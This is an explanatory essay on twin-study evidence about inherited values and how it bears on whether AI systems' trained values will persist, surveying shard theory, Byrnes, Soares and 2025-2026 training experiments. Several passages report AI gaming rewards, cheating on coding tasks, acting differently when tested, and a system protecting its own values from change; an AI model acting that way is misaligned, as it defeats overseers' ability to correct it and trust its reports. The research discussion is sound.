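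Uchiyama and colleagues also predict that heritability will generally be higher in culturally uniform societies, because people's environments differ less there. But a uniform culture can also mask genetic effects, which lowers heritability. Suppose genes contribute 0.4 to the variance in an attitude and the environment contributes 0.6. If a strict norm halves the environmental variance, heritability rises from 40% to 0.4/0.7, or 57%. If the norm also halves the size of every genetic effect, the genetic variance falls to a quarter, and heritability drops to 0.1/0.4, or 25%. Uchiyama and colleagues recognise that the outcome depends on which tendency is stronger. But unless researchers can measure both in advance, the theory can explain either result after the fact.

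Such predictions are hard to test with existing twin samples. By Uchiyama and colleagues' count, only 2% of the twin pairs in Polderman and colleagues' meta-analysis came from outside the West and north-east Asia. Even differences between Western populations, such as the one between Virginia and Australia in the heritability of attitudes to "socialism", may reflect chance or question wording rather than political culture.

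The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 29 commentaries on the article. Burt (2022) agrees that cultural evolution deserves attention but calls the model underdeveloped and its emphasis on heritability misguided. Burt also objects that the model's idea of culture is vague and that it neglects social structure. The prediction about uniform societies supports the first of these objections, since its direction depends on details the model does not specify. But the example of reading shows that changes in heritability can reveal something about society, even if heritability is a poor guide to how a trait develops.

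Waring, Wood and Xue (2021), in *Culture is Reducing Genetic Heritability and Superseding Genetic Adaptation*, accept the framework and propose a long-term trend in which cultural adaptation gradually replaces genetic adaptation. This is plausible where technology compensates for bodily weaknesses, as sunscreen and glasses do, but it fits education less well. Uchiyama and colleagues cite several studies in which the heritability of educational attainment rose as opportunities became more equal, though not all the evidence supports this pattern.

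*Differential application of cultural practices at the family and individual levels* (2022) describes a problem that better sampling would not solve. Families may apply a practice differently to each child because of the child's genes. For instance, parents may put more sunscreen on a fair child, or spend more time teaching a child to share if she seldom shares unprompted. Researchers then cannot separate the influence of the practice from that of the genes, because the practice depends on the same genes whose effects it masks. If parents put the most effort into their least considerate child, moral teaching could be very effective and still seem to do little, because the children who received the most teaching would end up only about as considerate as the others.

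*The evolutionary dance between culture, genes, and everything in between* (2022) offers the more hopeful view that fuller measurement of culture would reveal the true range of genetic effects on behaviour. In their reply, *Integrating cultural evolution and behavioral genetics* (2022), Uchiyama and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to misconceptions about heritability and culture. They also extend the framework to development and power, which partly addresses Burt's complaint about social structure.

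### Homes outside the sampled range

Twin and adoption studies sample mostly ordinary homes, and adoption agencies narrow the range further by screening applicants. Researchers need to study children who grew up without such a home to learn what these homes have in common.

The fall of the Romanian government in December 1989 exposed conditions in the country's orphanages, where many children had little food, few toys and no adult who regularly looked after them. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children adopted by British families who came from Romania before they were three and a half, most of them from institutions, and compared them with 52 children adopted within Britain. How long a child had spent in an institution depended largely on the child's age when the government fell, so it was less likely than usual to reflect the child's own character.

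In 2017 Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues reported how the adoptees were doing as young adults. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution had about as few problems as the British adoptees. Those who had spent longer were more likely to have symptoms of autism, concentrate poorly and be too friendly with strangers, even after some twenty years in ordinary families. About a fifth of this longer-stay group had been free of such problems at every assessment.

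A controlled experiment supports the view that the institutions caused much of the harm. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers randomly assigned 136 young children living in institutions to foster care or to the usual arrangements. The children in foster care later formed more secure attachments to their caregivers. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the difference came from the children's genes.

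An influence like this can be devastating and yet barely affect C. If one child in 1,000 grew up in such an institution, and this lowered the child's concern for others by two standard deviations, it would add only 0.001 × 0.999 × 2², or about 0.004, to the variance in the whole population. Even a perfectly representative twin study would attribute less than half a percent of the variance to it, and real twin studies rarely include such children.

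The Romanian studies show that some parts of normal social development depend on care that almost every family provides. Twin studies can measure the effect of growing up in one ordinary home rather than another, but not the effect of having a home at all. The Romanian studies are about attachment and social behaviour more than moral values, so they do not show that children need a loving home to learn that cruelty is wrong.

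### Evidence that could reveal shared machinery

To find out whether shared values depend on an inherited mechanism, researchers need to compare cases with and without that mechanism, or with and without the experience that might replace it. Studies of infants look for a response before children have had much chance to learn it. If newborns preferred kind behaviour to cruel behaviour, the preference would be hard to attribute to teaching. This evidence becomes weaker as infants get older. The youngest children who helped in the Colorado study were 14 months old and had already spent more than a year being comforted by adults. But a response that infants lack could still be innate, because some inherited mechanisms, such as those that cause puberty, don't start working until long after birth.

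Cross-cultural studies look for values that recur in societies with little contact, but such values could still be learned, because people everywhere face similar problems and can learn similar solutions. Uchiyama and colleagues point out that humans depend on cooked food, since our jaws are too weak and our guts too short to do without it, yet we have no genes for making fire or cooking. A practice can therefore be nearly universal and necessary for survival even though each generation has to learn it. A ban on murder within the group could likewise be universal but learned, because groups without one fall apart.

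A trait can also evolve to depend on something the environment reliably provides. Most animals make their own vitamin C, which requires a gene called GLO. In some species that get plenty of the vitamin from their food, including humans, the gene no longer works. Inherited machinery for caring about others could likewise be incomplete without the affection that nearly every infant receives, as the Romanian results suggest for attachment.

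A chimpanzee raised in a human home hears a great deal of speech but doesn't learn to talk, so the difference between it and a child in the same home must come largely from genes. Comparing the two species changes what Morris calls the reference population. The genes needed for speech are nearly universal among humans, so they explain little of the variance in who can talk, but they would explain almost all of it in a population of humans and chimpanzees. Similar comparisons could show whether an animal given human company and care comes to share human concerns, although it is much harder to tell what an animal values than whether it talks.

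Rare mutations allow comparisons within our own species. Uchiyama and colleagues note that researchers understand fairly well how some single mutations cause intellectual disability, while the more than 1,000 genes linked to ordinary differences in intelligence each explain a tiny fraction of the variance. The same might be true of values. If a mutation removed someone's concern for others but left other abilities intact, it would suggest that everyone else has machinery supporting that concern, which a twin study of ordinary people would miss. But the effect of breaking a part does not by itself show what the part does, just as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to a faulty rubber seal does not show that rubber seals make shuttles fly.

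## The dispute over inherited values and AI, 2022 to 2026

Twin studies entered the debate about AI in 2022, when an evolutionary psychologist used them to attack a new theory of where human values come from. AI researchers care about the question because they want to know whether a system that behaves well today will still do so once it is far more capable. Most current AI systems are gradient-trained, meaning that a computer makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside the system to reduce its errors or raise its reward (a score for good performance). What a system tends to pursue or avoid comes from this training, because developers don't write its values into it line by line. Humans are the obvious comparison, since they also learn much of what they care about, and most don't turn cruel as they become more able.

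Set out in steps, the argument from human values to AI is:

1. People usually keep their basic values as their abilities grow.
2. They acquire those values largely by learning.
3. Learned values therefore tend to last while the learner becomes more capable.
4. Gradient-trained systems also acquire their values by learning.
5. The values that an AI system learns in training will therefore probably last as it becomes more capable.

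Critics object that learning alone may not explain why human values last. People also inherit brain circuits that make some experiences rewarding or aversive, and so steer what they learn to value. These circuits work throughout life, so affection still feels good at 50 and a friend's distress still hurts. New learning therefore keeps reinforcing much the same values. Gradient-trained systems have no such circuits, and their values may drift once their situation changes.

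The claim that people keep their values as their abilities grow also needs more support. Personality is least stable in early childhood, when abilities grow fastest, and settles as abilities stop growing. Studies of stability therefore don't support the claim, though children may still keep the values that everyone shares, which these studies cannot measure.

### Why some researchers expect good values to last

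In 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that values should carry over to new situations more easily than abilities do, mainly because judging is easier than doing. Checking a proof takes less skill than finding one, and a person can know that making a deadly virus is wrong without knowing how to make one. Developers who train AI systems on human feedback often use a reward model, which predicts how people would rate each answer and can guide training well even as a small addition to the main system. Language models also learn a good deal about values from predicting text, because people write about values constantly. Millidge considered the models' ethical judgements not obviously worse than those of humans.

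Millidge added that uncertainty is easier to handle in values than in abilities. A system that can't tell whether an outcome is good can treat it as bad and avoid it, but it has to experiment if it doesn't know how to do something. Children also know what they want years before they are able to get it.

These are good reasons to expect a capable system to understand human values, but weaker reasons to expect it to act on them. A con artist also needs to know what his victims consider fair. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* similarly argues that training favours simple solutions, which helps a system act intelligently in new situations but does much less to make it act in line with human values. The main danger is therefore that the system will understand what its supervisors want but not act on it. Millidge's example of children also supports the critics, because much of what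 small children want comes from hunger, pain and the need for comfort, which depend on inherited circuits.

Some researchers conclude from evolution that training cannot reliably instil a goal, because natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception. Quintin Pope, a doctoral student in computer science in 2022, disputed this popular argument, replying that evolution never gave anyone the goal of leaving descendants. It supplied reward circuits, and each person learned values from them during one lifetime. He concluded that AI training should be compared with a lifetime of learning, in which people come to value things connected with their rewards. This comparison is fairer, but it also makes the choice of rewards more important, a point the critics emphasise.

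### Why others think kindness is peculiar to humans

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the opposite view. In his essay *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he mainly argued that capabilities generalise better than alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want. Later that year he considered whether an AI system might become kind simply because its training rewarded it for getting on with others. He granted that there is some evidence for this, since people without a conscience have not taken over the human population, partly because others can often tell who really cares about them.

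Soares replied that kindness helped our ancestors win allies and so raise more children, but that a different kind of mind could win allies without it, for example by building a reputation for honesty or making its plans easy to inspect. Human kindness also has many adjustable details, such as how long patience lasts, which kinds of cheating provoke anger and how far a person takes on someone else's goals. A system that settled these details differently might treat people in ways that nobody would call kind.

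Soares also suggested that empathy depends on a quirk of the brain. People may use the same circuits to understand themselves and others, so imagining someone else's pain can easily trigger their own. An AI system might represent humans and itself in entirely different ways, and so predict a person's pain accurately without having any state that functions as pain does in us. Finally, a system that thinks about its own goals may find that they conflict. If its kindness applied only to people in front of its camera, it might extend that kindness to everyone or discard it as an inconsistency.

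The twin finding that sharing feelings is more heritable than recognising them is consistent with the suggestion about empathy, but doesn't test it because the finding concerns differences between people. Soares's examples show that training could produce an unkind system, but not how often it would. They apply most directly to arbitrary minds. A language model starts from an enormous amount of human writing, which makes some of the ways of getting the details wrong less likely.

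Steven Byrnes gives a different reason for caution. He imagines a designer who gave humans their drives 100,000 years ago so that they would pass on their genes, and who returns today. People still like sweet food, as she intended, but they now have ice cream, and some take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. They still enjoy exploring, but many do it in video games. Their drives have not changed, but their growing power over their surroundings has changed how they act on them. If he is right, even inherited drives do not guarantee that conduct stays the same as abilities grow. The example works best for pleasures such as food, though, and concern for one's children seems to have changed much less.

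### Shard theory and the argument about heritability

In September 2022 Pope and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, published shard theory, an account of how people acquire values. According to the theory, the genome provides fairly simple reward circuits, and most of the brain's other circuits begin nearly random and learn from experience. When an action leads to reward, the brain becomes more likely to choose it again in similar situations. A child who gets a warm smile after sharing a biscuit may start to share when that person is present, and later share with other people too. Pope and Turner call these learned influences on decisions "shards" and say that a person's values consist of them.

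Their main reason is that genes can't easily refer to things that a person has yet to learn. Suppose evolution favoured a fear of death. The neurons that represent death differ from one adult to the next, and a small child has no concept of death. The genome therefore can't specify which neurons to connect to a fear circuit. But it can make pain unpleasant, and the person may then learn to fear death.

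The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied in October 2022 that shard theory was a version of the "blank slate" view, in which upbringing explains nearly everything, and that behavioural genetics had refuted it. He cited evidence that political, religious and moral values are heritable, that the shared environment usually has little effect on them, and that heritability often increases with age. Brain scans of relatives show genetic influence throughout the cortex, not only in the older regions that handle reward. A 2019 meta-analysis of 476 estimates found an average heritability of 0.24 for animal behaviour.

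Miller also rejected the argument about learned concepts. He wrote that genes build slightly different versions of an adaptation and natural selection keeps those that work, so genes never need access to the finished design. He thought Pope and Turner's reasoning would also imply that evolution could not have produced a spine or a retina.

Shard theory's developers were surprised by the label. In their reply, one of them guessed that genes explain about 50% of the variance in a typical trait, including values. They said the theory describes how genes influence values and predicts no particular heritability, although it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. They also saw no reason why everyone should have identical reward circuits. Breeders domesticated foxes by selecting the tamest, which would have been impossible unless the foxes differed genetically in something like what they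 find rewarding.

A short calculation shows why their position is consistent. Suppose genes fix how rewarding a person finds other people's smiles, and nothing else. Over the years this reward and the person's own experiences together determine how much she values helping strangers:

value = 0.70 × strength of reward + 0.71 × experience

If both influences have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, the reward contributes 0.70², or 49%, of the variance in the value, so a twin study would find a heritability of about 49%. Yet every person in this example has learned the value, and no gene contains anything about strangers or helping.

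Miller's central inference therefore fails. Heritable values would refute the claim that everyone has the same reward circuits and differs only in upbringing, but Pope and Turner do not claim this. The inference from age also fails. Miller is right that heritability should fall as experience accumulates if genes act only before birth, but reward circuits act throughout life. Byrnes, who joined the discussion, gave the example of a girl who is genetically disposed to like authoritarian ideas but becomes authoritarian only as an adult, when she first comes across arguments that appeal to her. This would fit the finding that genetic influence on political attitudes first appears at about 20. In any case, heritability does not rise with age for every trait, since the heritability of personality falls between infancy and adulthood.

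The evidence from the brain doesn't settle the matter either. Byrnes accepts that genes determine the cortex's large-scale wiring, and compares the cortex to an artificial image-recognition network. Engineers decide how the network's layers connect, but it still has to learn what a cat looks like. The comparison with the spine misses the point of the original argument, because a learned concept, unlike a spine, doesn't always form in the same place. Miller is right, though, that evolution may find indirect routes that nobody has thought of. Byrnes grants that people could have an inherited disposition to fear death if it worked partly through learning.

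Pope and Turner's side also argued that the genome is too small to specify an adult brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs of two bits each, or 6 billion bits, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, more than 16,000 for each bit. Another participant objected that a short computer program can produce a very large output. Genes can therefore build large structures that follow simple rules, even though the genome's size limits how many independent details they can specify. That limit supports the view that people learn most of what they know, but it doesn't show that inherited rewards must be crude.

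Miller also mistakenly counted local culture as part of the shared environment (C), and so took a low C to mean that culture matters little. A commenter pointed out that C leaves out the effects of a culture that everyone in the study shares. The commenter added that people's choice of surroundings is heritable, so any theory in which surroundings shape values also predicts heritable values.

One of Miller's later replies is more useful than his original argument. He recalled that Cosmides and Tooby had long argued that the genome leaves out whatever a normal environment reliably supplies. Lungs, for example, need air at a certain pressure to grow properly, but they don't learn their structure from the air. Values may likewise depend on both inherited circuits and a normal human childhood. An AI system has neither, so this possibility weakens the argument from human values to AI.

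### Byrnes's steering system

Byrnes has given the most detailed account of what the inherited machinery might be. He divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and an innate steering part, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning part acquires knowledge and makes plans. The steering part supplies rewards and changes on a developmental schedule; for instance, puberty increases the sex drive.

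AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, received a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. From this simple rule it learned extremely complicated preferences between board positions. If the programmers had reversed the signs, the same learning process would have produced a program that tried to lose. Byrnes thinks that changing a newborn's innate rewards would have a similarly large effect on the adult.

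Social rewards present the same difficulty as the fear of death. The steering part can't understand a sentence, so it can't directly detect that a friend has just complimented someone. Byrnes proposes that genes can specify what a circuit should predict and leave the circuit to learn how. For example, a circuit for predicting a blow to the face learns to react to a raised fist, and then to the thought of a certain bully. Innate detectors for faces, voices, touch and ways of walking could similarly train a circuit to react whenever someone thinks about another person. The steering part could then respond to that thought even though no gene specifies which neurons represent the other person.

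In 2024 and 2025, Byrnes proposed that such circuits produce two important social drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes other people's pleasure feel good and their suffering feel bad. "Approval Reward" makes it feel good when others think well of us. Byrnes attributes pride, the pursuit of status and respect for social norms to this second drive. It can also work when nobody is watching; for example, a man may refuse to lie because honesty has become part of how he sees himself.

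Byrnes expects AI systems to lack these drives unless someone deliberately builds them in. A reward function contains only what its programmers put there, and nobody yet knows how to write one that produces sympathy. He also doubts that copying the human drives would be enough. A very powerful system that had only sympathy might keep everyone permanently drugged because it would make them feel good. Human honesty may depend partly on the risk of being caught, which such a system would hardly face. People who are isolated or have unchecked power also sometimes lose their principles. If so, human values last partly because other people keep responding to what we do. This fits the finding that people's environments account for most of the increase in personality stability with age.

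The account remains a hypothesis. Twin studies of empathy are compatible with it, but would be with many other circuits too. Byrnes is writing mainly about future AI that learns as the brain does, with rewards as its main source of motivation. Language models learn much of their behaviour by predicting human writing before any reward is involved, so his conclusions apply to them less directly.

### What developers can do that evolution could not

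Optimists reply that AI systems don't need inherited machinery because developers have better tools than evolution or parents. Developers choose all the examples a system learns from, can reward it thousands of times a day, and can train it to follow a long written description of the behaviour they want. Evolution could give people only rough drives, and parents can't directly reward a child's generous thoughts.

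Byrnes agrees that someone who could read a system's thoughts and reward exactly the right ones would produce a system with the right values. In practice, he argues, the reward usually depends on what the system does. If developers rewarded it for confessing to misconduct, it might learn to confess falsely, or to misbehave so that it had something to confess. To reward it for describing its intentions honestly, they would need an independent way of knowing those intentions. More control over rewards therefore helps only to the extent that developers can tell what to reward.

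Another reply is that an advanced system might protect its own values. A person can't prevent her drives from changing at puberty, but a system that controlled its own rewards could keep them as they are, because changing them would make it less likely to achieve its current goals. Its values would then last without anything like human reward circuits. But bad values would last equally well, so the outcome would depend on whether the system had good values when it gained that control.

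The critics' argument is also weaker for systems that stop learning once training ends. Such a system needs nothing to keep its values stable, although it may still apply them badly in new situations. The lack of lifelong reward machinery matters most for systems that keep learning, because their values will depend on the rewards they receive later.

### A cross-fostering experiment with language models

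Biologists sometimes separate the effects of inheritance and upbringing by swapping newborn animals between mothers, a method called cross-fostering. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did something similar with language models. A model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. It is then fine-tuned, in this case on examples of how to follow instructions.

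Itzhak and his colleagues took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each separately on the instructions its makers had originally used and on those used for the other model. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, which determine chance events such as the order of the examples. They then scored the models on 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. For most biases, they compared answers to a neutral question with answers to a version designed to trigger the bias, using 1,000 test cases per bias. Scores could range from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no bias.

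If the biases came mainly from fine-tuning, models fine-tuned on the same instructions should have similar scores. If they came mainly from pretraining, models built from the same pretrained model should be more alike. The silhouette score in the table measures how well each grouping fits. It is 1 when the groups are perfectly separate and around zero when they overlap completely.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
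|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| Fine-tuning instructions | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |

Pretraining predicts the pattern of biases better than fine-tuning does. When an algorithm sorted the models into two groups by more detailed scores, with no information about their training, the groups matched the models' pretraining with only two exceptions. The result also held for versions of two other models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, that other developers had fine-tuned.

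But even the better grouping, by pretraining, was loose: models with the same pretraining were only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with about 4% for models with the same instructions. Chance also affected individual scores considerably. When Itzhak and colleagues repeated the original fine-tuning and averaged the three runs, the scores correlated at only 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the original models. The main experiment also used just two pretrained models, which differed in design and size as well as training text, so it could not show which difference mattered. A cross-fostering study with only two mothers would have the same weakness.

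The comparison with heredity is also imperfect because pretraining is a kind of learning. The result therefore gives some support to the argument from human values. Tendencies that a gradient-trained system learned early survived later training on different material, without any inherited mechanism to maintain them. The result does not show that these tendencies would survive a large increase in the system's ability.

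Cognitive biases also differ from values. A bias is a systematic error, such as letting irrelevant wording affect a decision, while a value guides what someone tries to achieve in many different situations. The general instructions were not meant to remove biases, and fine-tuning that rewarded honesty or fairness might change a model's values far more than those instructions changed its biases.

### Training models to be beneficial

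OpenAI tested training of that kind in 2026. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, wrote realistic conversations to train 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives rewards for good ones. In one conversation, a user can't find a medical trial that the model cited earlier and asks whether it is real, and the model receives a reward for withdrawing the claim. The new conversations made up 5% of the training, and a comparison model received the same amount of ordinary training instead.

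The trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and helpfulness, and its scores across all 53 were 9.1 percentage points higher on average. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. In a stricter experiment, the new conversations were all about health, and that model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On one of those 17, which gave it a chance to cheat on impossible programming tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

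The improvement depended more on the rewards than on the conversations. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests in this comparison. Optimists can take this as evidence that well-chosen rewards shape behaviour far beyond the original examples. It also supports Byrnes's view that much depends on what the designers reward.

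Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to undo the good behaviour by fine-tuning a model to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far its scores fell, compared with those of a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning:

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after beneficial training |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health advice for professionals | 0.30 | 0.21 |
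| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Beneficial training did little to protect the health advice itself, but it largely stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects. Of these results, this one bears most directly on whether values last. But the comparison is not quite fair, because any long course of reinforcement learning might have made the model harder to change. In a better-controlled test, the researchers instructed the models to act as a bad medical adviser. The average score fell from 0.455 to 0.336 for the model with beneficial training, and from 0.395 to 0.144 for a model with the same amount of ordinary training.

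Some of the improvement could come from the trained model refusing more often. It refused 23.9% of requests in the safety tests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% in everyday conversations, up from 1.5%. But it also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered. A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. The average gain was 3.6 points on 16 tests based on real users' conversations, compared with 9.1 overall, so some of the overall gain may not carry over to ordinary use.

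Training models on documents about good behaviour has given less consistent results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents that portray well-behaved AI, between pretraining and fine-tuning. The documents affected the model's behaviour in situations similar to those they described, but in more realistic conversations and tasks it scored about the same whether the documents portrayed aligned or misaligned AI. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite a more encouraging 2026 study, *Teaching Claude Why*, in which documents that explained the reasons for good behaviour worked better than examples of it, and some of the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. Models therefore seem able to absorb values from text, but developers can't rely on it.

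These experiments tested whether a model's good behaviour carried over to new topics and withstood pressure at roughly one level of ability. Their results make lasting values more plausible, but none of them followed a model's values through a large rise in ability, so whether values would survive one remains an open question.

### What A, C and E would imply for the argument

A high estimate of A for a value such as concern for strangers would fit the critics' claim that inherited machinery shapes values, but it would fit shard theory equally well, because the value could still be learned. It would also not show whether the value lasts. Both genes and environment contribute to stability in adult personality.

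A low estimate of A, the share of variance attributed to additive genetic effects, would still not support the argument for AI. It could mean either that no inherited mechanism is involved or that everyone inherits the same one.

A high C would support the claim that people learn their values, provided that similarity between spouses didn't explain it. A C that stayed high long after children had left home would be the most helpful result, because their parents would no longer be there to reward them. Adoptees over 30 still resemble their adoptive parents in political attitudes, but the effect seems small, and their own reward circuits have been working throughout. A low C would not show that teaching is weak, since nearly all families may teach the same thing. Developers can also vary an AI system's training far more than ordinary families vary a child's upbringing.

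What a high E implies for AI depends on what it consists of. If it is mostly measurement error, it implies nothing about AI. If it reflects passing moods and circumstances, the value is less stable than the argument assumes. If it reflects lasting differences between people with the same genes and the same home, then chance can lead similar learners to different values. Two AI systems with the same training but different random seeds might then end up with different values, as happened to some extent with cognitive biases, and developers would have to test each system separately. A low E would mean that chance matters little once genes and upbringing are fixed, at least in learners with human reward circuits.

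All the twins in these studies have those circuits, so the presence of the circuits contributes nothing to A, C or E, and no twin study can show what would happen to learned values without them. Gradient-trained systems learn without these circuits, and researchers could therefore study the question directly. This would require measuring the same values repeatedly as a system became more capable, keeping its rewards constant in some training runs and changing them in others.
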